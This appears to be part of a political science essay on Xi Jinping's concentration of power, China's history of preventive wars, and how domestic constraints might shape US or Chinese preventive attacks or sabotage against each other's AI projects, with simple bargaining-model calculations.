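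Xi has also not named a successor, although the party had picked both him and Hu at least five years before they took over. An heir gives ambitious officials somebody else to court and any plotters an obvious replacement. Without one, plotters have to agree on who should rule next as well as on removing Xi, and every additional conversation is dangerous. The next party congress will meet in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) reports that Xi, who is 73, is widely expected to secure a fourth term. A leader who plans to stay in office will have to deal with the consequences of decline himself.

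### Appointments

Formally, the roughly 200 full members of the party's Central Committee elect the Politburo, its smaller Standing Committee and the general secretary. But they owe their jobs to the leaders they elect. Shirk calls this "reciprocal accountability" and compares it to the relationship between the pope and the cardinals, except that cardinals keep their votes until they turn 80, while a Central Committee member keeps the seat only as long as the general secretary and the Standing Committee allow.

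Xi has made the relationship more one-sided. In 2007 and 2012 the committee held straw polls on candidates for the top posts, and many people believe Xi became Hu's successor because he beat Li Keqiang in the 2007 poll. In 2017 Xi replaced the polls with interviews, 57 of which he conducted himself. Nine of the 15 new Politburo members that year were his family friends or former colleagues, though the Standing Committee still included people associated with Jiang and Hu. In 2022 he filled the Standing Committee with allies.

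A 2026 article in China Leadership Monitor describes a system in which Xi's faction holds all the power but contains smaller factions. Those factions have reason to compete for his favor, which makes it harder for them to unite against him. A challenge could still come from them if he were seriously weakened.

Xi can also remove the people formally entitled to vote him out. Among the personnel changes at the Central Committee's October 2026 meeting, the Chinese news outlet Caixin lists the expulsion from the party of 24 full members, more than a tenth of the total, and nine alternates. By Shirk's figures, the party's discipline commission punished 17 full members and 17 alternates in Xi's entire first term.

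### The army's high command

The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces. Xi chairs it and is its only civilian. In 2022 it had seven members, but purges had removed three of the six generals by late 2025. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that their removal from the state commission in August left Xi and one other active member. The party expelled both men in September, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

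The surviving general, Zhang Shengmin, helps run the army's internal discipline. He joined the Politburo in October, and Wu notes that it had no representative of the armed forces until then. Zhang and Xi are the commission's only two members, so Zhang cannot form a majority against him.

Zhang Youxia's fall is especially significant because he had been a close ally of Xi. As early as 2018, Shirk quoted the China specialist Tai Ming Cheung as saying that Xi controlled the army more completely than Mao, who had to share power with marshals from the revolution. Nobody in the current high command has the standing those marshals had.

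The purges also reach well below the commission. *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (Zhang, 2026) reports one round of dismissals in June. *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that purges had probably removed more than 100 senior commanders from their posts since 2022.

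### Scores for personalism

The most relevant dataset, Geddes, Wright and Frantz's personalism index, doesn't cover Xi because it ends in 2010, two years before he took over. Most of its eight components describe how power is divided between the leader and his party and between the leader and the security forces. Their broader classification counts China as a party-run regime from 1949 onward, so it puts Mao and Hu in the same category even though they ruled very differently.

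In 2018, Frantz, Wright and Andrea Kendall-Taylor judged Xi against the index's criteria in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman*. They concluded that he had "not yet crossed the threshold" into personalist dictatorship but was moving closer. Loyalty to Xi already determined who reached high office, and he largely controlled appointments to the party leadership and the security services. But he had risen through an established party, competence still mattered for promotion, and he had no security force loyal to him alone. Since then he has taken a third term and purged most of the high command, so their verdict is probably out of date.

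Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, say that Xi has systematically removed institutional checks, but their statistical analysis also stops in 2010. Jadeja (2022), in *China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping*, uses a later series, V-Dem's Person of the Leader Index, and reports that China's score was very high under Mao, fell substantially, and approached Mao's level again in 2017. The index measures how far a government portrays its leader as extraordinary, so it is better evidence of a personality cult than of whether colleagues could dismiss the leader.

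The changes in appointments and the army are stronger evidence than any of these scores. They suggest China is now closer to a boss regime than a machine, though nobody will know whether insiders can remove Xi unless they try.

### What might still restrain Xi

Shirk considered Xi "unfettered domestically" by 2018 and warned that a rash decision in a crisis over Taiwan could lead to war. But Shirk also thought Xi's behavior might provoke resistance. Shirk cites Milan Svolik's count that insiders carried out two-thirds of the overthrows of authoritarian rulers between 1946 and 2008. The Wire China (2022) reported that members of the Chinese elite were frustrated by Xi's overreach and refusal to share power.

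Svolik's figure shows who usually overthrows dictators, but it doesn't measure how likely a dictator is to fall. China's history suggests the odds of removal there are low. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, yet he remained party chairman. When Defense Minister Peng Dehuai criticized the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and the other leaders went along. Mao did leave much of the daily work of government to colleagues for a few years. Xi's colleagues might likewise be able to slow or weaken his decisions after a failure, even if they couldn't remove him.

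Xi's own aims may be a more dependable restraint. *Burying Deng* (Czin 2025) argues that he has methodically broken the norms of Chinese politics to control the system rather than to revolutionize it. A leader who values control that much has reason to avoid a war that could destroy it. A war with the United States could stop much of China's trade, cut its oil imports and put millions of people out of work, all of which would threaten the party.

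In the worked example, a cost attached to every war barely changed the decision, so it matters more whether the economic damage would be greater now or later. Suppose China expected to become less vulnerable to sanctions, so that economic damage would reduce the value of a war by 0.25 today but only 0.1 later. If its chance of winning still fell from 0.6 to 0.4, attacking would be worth 0.35 and waiting 0.37, so China would wait even without a domestic penalty. Efforts to protect the economy from sanctions could therefore postpone a war while they are under way and remove a reason for restraint once they succeed.

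What party insiders would punish also matters. They would surely resent a lost war over Taiwan, but they might also resent a leader who let the island move permanently out of reach. If they punished both outcomes equally, the extra penalty for attacking first (k) would be close to zero. Even if insiders were quite capable of punishing Xi, that threat might then do little to deter him from starting a preventive war.

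### What the purges do to the chance of war

The purges have removed people who might have argued against a war or refused to carry one out. Li notes that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were among the few serving generals with battlefield experience, from fighting Vietnam in 1979 and the 1980s. Their replacements know what happened to them, so any who doubt that an invasion would work have strong reasons to keep quiet. Xi may therefore hear that his army is readier than it is.

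But the purges have also damaged the military he would have to use. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts in August. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) describes vacancies in key posts and doubts about readiness, particularly for a war over Taiwan. An invasion of the island would require ships, aircraft, missiles and ground troops to work together under commanders with little experience in their jobs. And if Xi believes the charges of corruption and disloyalty against his generals, he has good reason to distrust what they told him about the military's strength.

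A permanent weakness, like that from coup-proofing, hardly affects the preventive motive, but a temporary one affects it much more. If the purges cut the chance of winning today from 0.6 to 0.45 but left the later chance at 0.4, attacking would again be worth 0.35 and waiting 0.37, so waiting would be slightly better. Once new commanders had settled in, that reason to wait would disappear, but the officers who might have objected to an attack would still be gone. The purges could therefore make war less likely for a few years and more likely afterward.

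Stalin's purge of the Red Army in 1937 and 1938 had mixed effects on his willingness to go to war. He attacked Finland in 1939 and suffered enormous losses against a much smaller army, but he tried hard to avoid war with Germany, partly to gain time to rebuild. A damaged army may restrain a dictator mainly when the opponent is strong.

Insecurity at home has more often made Chinese leaders conciliatory than aggressive. Fravel, in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, found that they compromised in territorial disputes when they faced internal threats, including the revolt in Tibet, the instability after the Great Leap Forward and the crisis that followed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. This is evidence against the fear that a worried Xi would start a war to distract the public. But those threats came from rebels and popular discontent, and a leader who suspects his own generals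 may behave differently. Remote borderland was also far easier to give up than the claim to Taiwan would be.

### How Mao and Deng used force

*Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008) reports that China has had 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and used force in six of them. It offered concessions in 17, and its wars gained it little land it did not already control. Fravel explains the use of force by a state's bargaining power in a dispute, which depends on how much of the land each side holds and how much military power each can project over it. A state that sees its position in a dispute weakening therefore has a preventive motive to fight over that one border.

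Thomas Christensen argues more broadly in *Windows and War* (2006) that Chinese leaders have repeatedly used force, sometimes against much stronger opponents, because they thought a window of opportunity was closing or a window of vulnerability was opening.

| Year | Leader | Opponent | What Chinese leaders feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Mao | United States and its allies in Korea | A lasting American military presence on China's border |
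| 1962 | Mao | India | Indian outposts spreading through disputed territory |
| 1969 | Mao | Soviet Union | A Soviet military buildup along the border |
| 1979 | Deng | Vietnam | A Vietnamese alliance with the Soviet Union |

Mao had a preventive motive for entering the Korean War, but he also needed some consent from his colleagues. As American-led forces advanced north in October 1950, he argued that China would be worse off if it waited. It would have to guard a long frontier indefinitely and might still have to fight an enemy that had already secured Korea. The American army approaching the border was also an immediate danger, so the motive was not purely preventive. Several colleagues doubted that China could sustain a war so soon after its civil war, and Lin Biao, a leading general, declined to command the troops. Mao spent days winning the others over.

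China's 1962 attack on India fits Fravel's theory closely. India had been setting up posts in disputed areas since late 1961, while China was weak from famine and worried about unrest in Tibet. Domestic trouble had made Chinese leaders more willing to compromise in other disputes, but in this one Mao decided on war together with other senior leaders and generals. China defeated the Indian army within about a month and then withdrew from much of the land it had taken.

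Mao took the greatest risk when he was least constrained. By March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island in the Ussuri River, the Cultural Revolution had destroyed much of the party's senior leadership. Mao probably meant to deter the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous year. Instead, Soviet leaders considered attacking China's nuclear program, and Chinese leaders feared a general war. Weeks's theory would predict such behavior from a boss, though Mao had also chosen to fight a nuclear power in 1950, when he still had to persuade his colleagues.

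Deng's invasion of Vietnam shows that a Chinese leader could start a war under a more collective system. Deng had become the most powerful figure in the party, but Hua Guofeng was still its chairman, and Deng consulted other senior leaders, some of whom reportedly had doubts. Vietnam had allied itself with the Soviet Union and overthrown China's ally in Cambodia. Deng kept the war short and withdrew after about a month. The army performed badly and suffered heavy losses, but Deng kept his position, so insiders did not punish him for a costly war as they are expected to in a machine.

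Fear of a worsening position seems to have contributed to all four decisions. It is less clearly the primary cause of any of them, because China also wanted to answer a threat, support an ally or punish a neighbor. China's official accounts call the 1962 and 1979 wars counterattacks in self-defense, so even leaders who do not answer to voters have wanted their wars to look provoked.

The four cases are poor evidence of how often elite opposition prevents war, because a list of wars omits those that colleagues talked a leader out of. China has not fought a major war since 1979. It had a collective leadership for much of that time, which may have restrained it, but its leaders also had good reason to wait because its economy and army were growing faster than most of its rivals'. A Chinese leader as powerful as Xi who expects lasting decline would be a new case.

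### Chinese public opinion

In *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2018), Bell and Quek gave Chinese respondents a scenario about a country's nuclear program, much like the one Tomz and Weeks had used. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, along with information about alliances and trade. Respondents were less willing to use force against democracies, as Western publics had been in earlier studies. If citizens of an autocracy also draw this distinction, public attitudes alone cannot explain why democracies seldom fight one another, and the explanation would have to include the institutions that make leaders respond to those attitudes.

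Suong, Desposato and Gartzke (2020) reached a different result in *How 'Democratic' is the Democratic Peace*. Brazilians were less willing to use force against a democracy, but Chinese respondents did not appear to distinguish between democracies and other states once the researchers accounted for United Nations approval. In both countries, UN approval affected support for force more than the target's regime did. Bell and Quek's respondents may have assumed that an attack on an autocracy would have more international backing, though differences between the two studies' scenarios could also explain the disagreement.

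Censorship limits what either experiment can show. People who worry about giving a politically wrong answer may misstate how much they support a war. This should distort the overall level of support more than the difference between randomly assigned versions of a question, so Bell and Quek's comparison is more trustworthy than any estimate of how many Chinese citizens would back an attack. Censorship also affects what people sincerely believe, so an answer given in a calm year is a poor guide to opinion after weeks of official coverage of an enemy's provocations.

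Chinese public opinion responds to information about the likely resistance. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports an experiment in which learning about the invasion modestly increased support for using force. Information about Western military countermeasures reduced support for invading Taiwan, while information about economic sanctions had only a marginal effect. In a crisis, however, the party would control most of what people heard about possible countermeasures.

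## What this implies for a US–China rivalry over AI

Even a leader whom nobody at home can restrain needs a reason to start a preventive war, and AI could give one to leaders in Beijing or Washington. Most of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human performance across a wide range of tasks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research institute RAND, Karl Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: military and cyber power that other states cannot resist, a reliable defense against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. A government that believed its rival was about to gain all four would expect a steeper decline than Germany did in 1914 or Israel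 in 1956.

### The gap between the two countries

American companies make the most capable AI models, and the best Chinese models trail them by months. If China can copy each advance soon after it appears, its disadvantage never lasts, and a state that expects to catch up has little reason to fight. But if AI starts to improve itself with little human help, the United States might use those few months to pull far ahead.

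Better AI also doesn't automatically make a country more powerful. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's study for the Center for a New American Security, points out that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, weapons or influence. It would have to do so at a cost that compares well with other ways of getting them, which might sometimes be unworkable.

Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that China's AI community is not organized around AGI as Silicon Valley is, and may never be. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. This suggests that neither leader yet regards the other's AI program as an intolerable danger. The evidence is weak, though, because American and Iranian negotiators also had a meeting planned when Israel attacked Iran in June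 2025.

### Who expects attacks on AI projects

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang made an influential version of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) as an analogue of nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

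Critics doubt that this would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that large, well-funded AI projects may become very hard to sabotage, in which case deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* credits MAIM with starting a necessary debate but prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry able to withstand an attack, so that a rival would gain little by launching one.

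RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) also considered three scenarios for such an attack in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four main variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

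Little of this work considers how the two countries are governed. MAIM applies to any state that bids for dominance. RAND's four variables do not include regime type, although a domestic penalty could count as a cost of attacking. Burdette and Demelash do cite an earlier article by Weeks on the punishment autocrats may face at home for backing down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the race as a game with the United States and China as the two main players. The CNAS study treats politics mainly as something AGI would change.

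Leaving out domestic politics matters a good deal for MAIM, because deterrence requires each side to believe that the other would attack. Suppose the domestic penalty for an unprovoked attack is 0.05 for China's leader and 0.20 for an American president, and that a breakthrough by either country would cause the same decline for its rival as in the original worked example, where a penalty above 0.13 prevented war. China would attack to stop an American breakthrough, so the United States would have reason not to attempt one, but the president would not attack to stop a Chinese breakthrough, so China could go ahead. The penalty that keeps a democracy from starting a preventive war would therefore also weaken its ability to deter its rival. Sabotage that voters never hear about would partly restore that ability, but only while the sabotage still worked.

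### If China fears a decisive American lead

China would be the declining state if its leaders concluded that AI was about to give the United States a large and lasting advantage. In Schweller's theory, China would face no domestic obstacle to attacking, but the theory doesn't predict an attack, because a declining autocracy may form a defensive alliance instead. An alliance might be less useful here than in earlier rivalries, since few of China's potential allies could help it close a gap in AI.

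Scholars who dispute Schweller's argument would give less weight to China's form of government and more to how much its leaders expected to lose and their chances of success. Copeland's structural theory rests on similar factors, but in it the attacker is usually a militarily dominant state, and China does not dominate the United States. A Chinese attack would look more like Japan's in 1941. Copeland attributes that attack partly to trade restrictions, and American limits on sales of advanced chips could have a similar effect if Chinese leaders came to believe they would never catch up. But the chip controls threaten China's growth in one technology, whereas the American oil embargo threatened to immobilize Japan's navy.

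The personalist argument gives the most worrying prediction for this case. Xi has removed most of the people who could punish him or question his forecasts, so he might attack over a smaller expected decline than a leader who answered to a politburo.

All these predictions depend on Chinese leaders expecting a lasting decline, and they might not. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first, then stealing or copying the results and trying to put them to better use. Attacking those companies would then be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control AGI built by a private company.

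*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that influential people in China appear more skeptical than Americans that today's approach, based on large language models, will lead to superintelligence. IAPS also expects China to follow American progress closely, because American AI projects probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. Good intelligence could reassure Chinese leaders that the gap was still small, or it could convince them that their skepticism had been wrong, which would make the expected decline seem much more sudden.

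### If the United States fears losing its lead

RAND's finding about monopolies applies most directly to the United States, since it is ahead. An American government with the only AGI might hold a large advantage for a few months and expect to lose it when China caught up. Schub's work suggests that this is especially dangerous, because even a small expected shift in power can make a state with a large initial advantage prefer to attack. The United States could also become the declining state if China overtook it.

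Schweller would expect the United States to rely on allies and build up its own strength in either situation. Export controls fit that prediction reasonably well, as do most of the measures CNAS recommends, including talks with allies and better tracking of frontier AI systems. An attack on China would be much stronger evidence against his theory than the wars with Iraq and Iran, because his exception for weak opponents would not cover it.

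Stokes's proposals go further. He recommends that American officials use a simulated crisis to work out under what conditions, and by what means, they would try to block a Chinese AGI project. Wilkins reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) that the options include strikes on Chinese data centers. The French technology site Developpez.com quotes Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. A former official at a research institute has more freedom to speak than the officer Truman dismissed in 1950, but the proposal fits Silverstone's view that the American norm against preventive war has weakened.

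The main positions in the debate disagree more about the United States than about China.

| Position | China fears an American lead | The United States fears losing its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Schweller | Autocracy leaves war open as an option | Alliances and a buildup, with no preventive war |
| His challengers | Depends on the expected loss and the odds | War is possible if leaders can connect China's progress with something voters already fear |
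| Structural view | Less likely, because China is not the dominant state | More likely, because the dominant state expects to decline |
| Personalist view | Xi would attack over a smaller decline than a constrained leader | A president would tolerate more decline than Xi would |

If China and the United States expect equal declines, Schweller and the personalist view both suggest that China is more likely to attack. But the two countries may expect different declines. With the penalties of 0.05 and 0.20 used above, a Chinese leader who expected his country's chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to 0.55 would wait, while an American president who expected it to fall from 0.6 to 0.2 would attack. Mueller's description of a fast follower and RAND's finding about monopolies both make it plausible that the United States would expect the larger decline.

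### Gradual decline

The worked example has assumed that the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in a single step. AI might instead change the balance a little at a time. If p(t) is the chance of winning in one period and p(t+1) the chance in the next, the declining state attacks when

p(t) − c > (1 − d) + d × [p(t+1) − c],

which rearranges to

p(t) − d × p(t+1) > (1 − d)(1 + c).

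With d = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11. For the single fall, the left-hand side is 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is greater than 0.11, so there is a war. If the same fall comes in four steps of 0.05, the left-hand side never reaches 0.11, so the declining state never attacks.

| Change in the chance of winning | p(t) − d × p(t+1) | Share the rising state must concede in that period |
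|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.55 | 0.105 | 95% |
| 0.55 to 0.50 | 0.100 | 90% |
| 0.50 to 0.45 | 0.095 | 85% |
| 0.45 to 0.40 | 0.090 | 80% |

This result assumes a bargain that real governments could seldom make. In the last column, the rising state keeps the peace by giving up nearly everything in dispute for four periods, knowing that it can keep 70 percent from then on. China and the United States might share AI technology or make concessions over trade, but neither could give up 95 percent of its interests in Asia for a few years and then take most of them back.

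Suppose the rising state can concede at most 80 percent in any period. A declining state whose leader faces no domestic penalty now attacks at the start, even though the shift is gradual. Working back from the last step shows that a penalty of about 0.03 is enough to prevent this war. If the same fall came all at once, the penalty would have to exceed 0.15. Even mild domestic constraints are therefore effective when the shift is gradual.

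The length of each period also matters. If all four steps came within a few weeks, diplomats would have no time to reach a new settlement after each one, and the effect would be close to that of a single fall. AI models can improve that quickly. But Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects a delay between the idea for a weapon and its use in war, because factories have to produce the weapon and armed forces have to reorganize around it. Mueller assumes that countries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely into their economies and armed forces. Military power might therefore shift much more slowly than AI test scores improve.

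### Persuading voters without a dramatic event

Gradual progress could also keep the domestic penalty high for an elected leader. As Brodie argued, a rise in an enemy's capability is not frightening enough by itself. A nuclear program at least gives a leader a deadline to point to, such as the six months in Tomz and Weeks's experiment. AI may have no comparable moment. CNAS warns that AGI may not emerge in a single, observable step, and *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognize a decisive AI capability only in hindsight.

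An American president would then have to explain why this month's Chinese model justified a war when last month's did not. Voters would also know that China could retaliate far more effectively than Iraq or Iran. The president might do better to wait for an event that made the danger vivid, such as a crippling cyberattack that officials blamed on Chinese AI, or a crisis over Taiwan. Mueller notes that in a war over the island, either country might attack the other's AI sector. In 1964, Johnson's advisers similarly left open the possibility of attacking China's nuclear program if the two countries were already fighting.

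Xi would have less need for a dramatic event, because he has fewer people to persuade. He could decide that a slow trend had become intolerable and choose when to act. But Chinese governments have presented their past wars as responses to provocation, so he would probably want a pretext too. Without a dramatic event, he might also hold back because he had no obvious reason to act this year instead of next.

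Researchers disagree about whether slower progress would be safer overall. In the same RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage answers that speed encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security. The calculation above supports slower progress, but it assumes that both states know how fast the balance is shifting, and in the situation that worries Kreps they do not.

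### Progress that is hard to see

In Debs and Monteiro's model (*Known Unknowns*, 2014), the threat of attack deters visible arms programs, so war results from hidden ones. Military work on AI is hard to observe. Satellites can find a large data center, but Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell from its visible features whether it was doing civilian or military work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for RAND, add that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical.

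In the model, perfect visibility deters an arms program, but it might not deter investment in AI. Companies build data centers to make money, and their governments want the economic growth. If either country gave up advanced AI, it would lose much more than military power. AI therefore partly resembles the other kind of power shift that Debs and Monteiro discuss, which comes from economic growth rather than a decision to arm.

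In the worked example, the larger the domestic penalty k, the more likely decline must seem before the leader attacks. Suppose the declining state thinks there is a probability q that its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.4 in the next period, and otherwise expects no change. If the rising state again concedes everything in the first period, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.2q) = 0.55 − 0.18q. Attacking is worth 0.5 − k, so the leader attacks when q is greater than (0.05 + k) ÷ 0.18.

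| Domestic penalty (k) | Probability of decline needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 56% |
| 0.10 | 83% |

The larger the penalty a leader faces at home, the surer he must be of a threat before attacking. A leader who faces no penalty would attack on a suspicion he thought was probably wrong, while one facing a penalty of 0.10 would need to be fairly sure it was right. A personalist ruler may also have worse evidence, if his intelligence chiefs report what he already believes. Elected leaders can act on bad evidence too, as the invasion of Iraq showed, particularly when the voters who would impose the penalty depend on the government for their information.

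*Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that uncertainty about future shifts in power can make war less likely. States in its model have to estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities, and they fight less often than states in standard models, which assume that everyone can foresee the shift. This is consistent with Debs and Monteiro, who model uncertainty about whether a rival is secretly arming rather than about how far the balance of power will move. Both kinds of uncertainty would exist in an AI race, and suspicion of a secret project would be the more dangerous. Leaders might know exactly how capable a Chinese or American model was but have little idea how it would affect the military balance, which would be a good reason to wait and see.

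### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons could easily matter more than regime type. In the original example, a cost attached to every war barely affected the decision until it reached half the value of everything in dispute. The risk of nuclear retaliation can push the cost above that level. If retaliation would destroy ten times the value in dispute, a 4 percent chance of it raises c, the cost of war, from 0.1 to 0.5. Any greater chance deters even a leader who faces no domestic penalty and expects his country to lose everything in later periods, because waiting is still worth 0.1.

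AI could change this result if it made one side invulnerable to nuclear attack, but Fearon thinks that very unlikely. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and isolate its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker had a near-perfect missile shield, the defender would have reason to deliver its weapons by other means, such as underwater drones or smuggling. Fearon concludes that even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state or force it to give up its vital interests.

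If Fearon is right, AI should not produce the kind of decline that would justify a major war. But a leader would act on his own estimate, and Mueller warns that mistaken fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack. He might accept a considerable nuclear risk if he thought the alternative was the destruction of his state. A personalist ruler might also accept that risk to save himself, if he expected American AI to help his enemies overthrow him. So regime type could matter even in the nuclear case, because it affects what the leader personally stands to lose.

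### Whether an attack would work

AI projects are much harder to destroy than a single reactor like Osiraq. Developers can copy a trained model to other sites, and researchers can resume work on other computers. Mueller thinks that crippling the American AI industry by force would take much more than a few strikes with low casualties. Spreading computing across more sites, including some in allied countries, would make it even harder. An attacker might therefore run a serious risk of war to gain a delay of only a few months.

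Doubts of this kind should restrain both elected and unelected leaders, if their advisers are honest with them. The doubts are weaker when the attacker wants only to slow its rival down during a crisis, or is already at war. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Like earlier attacks by autocracies on nuclear sites, the bombing was part of a war that had begun for other reasons. It showed that data centers are vulnerable, but it is little help in estimating how many data centers China or the United States would have to destroy to change the course of an AI race.

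### Covert attacks

Sabotage avoids most of the obstacles to an open attack. A government can corrupt software, damage a power supply or recruit an insider without asking its legislature or preparing its citizens for war. Mueller believes that attacks below some level would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though nobody can say in advance exactly where that level lies. Cyberattacks may also be so inexpensive that even a small chance of success makes them worthwhile.

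Constraints at home may push a democracy from open attack toward sabotage without reducing its wish to stop its rival. In the worked example, an elected leader with a domestic penalty of 0.20 prefers waiting, worth 0.37, to attacking, worth 0.30. If sabotage has a 30 percent chance of preserving the current balance, which would be worth 0.5, and otherwise changes nothing, it is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.409. A 10 percent chance that voters will find out and impose the full penalty reduces this to 0.389, which is still better than waiting. A leader with no domestic penalty would attack openly, because war would be worth 0.5.

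Regime type would probably matter most for open but limited attacks, such as a strike on a few data centers. The attacking government could not keep such a strike secret, and its leaders might convince themselves that the other side would not respond with nuclear weapons. Congress would have little time to object beforehand, so whether an American president held back would depend largely on how he expected voters to judge the result.

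Covert attacks also risk escalation, because the victim has to guess who was responsible. Large AI projects can fail through ordinary mistakes, and a government that expects sabotage may mistake such a failure for an attack. Officials who feared punishment for their own errors would have a strong reason to blame a foreign enemy, and a ruler who believed them might retaliate for an attack that never took place.
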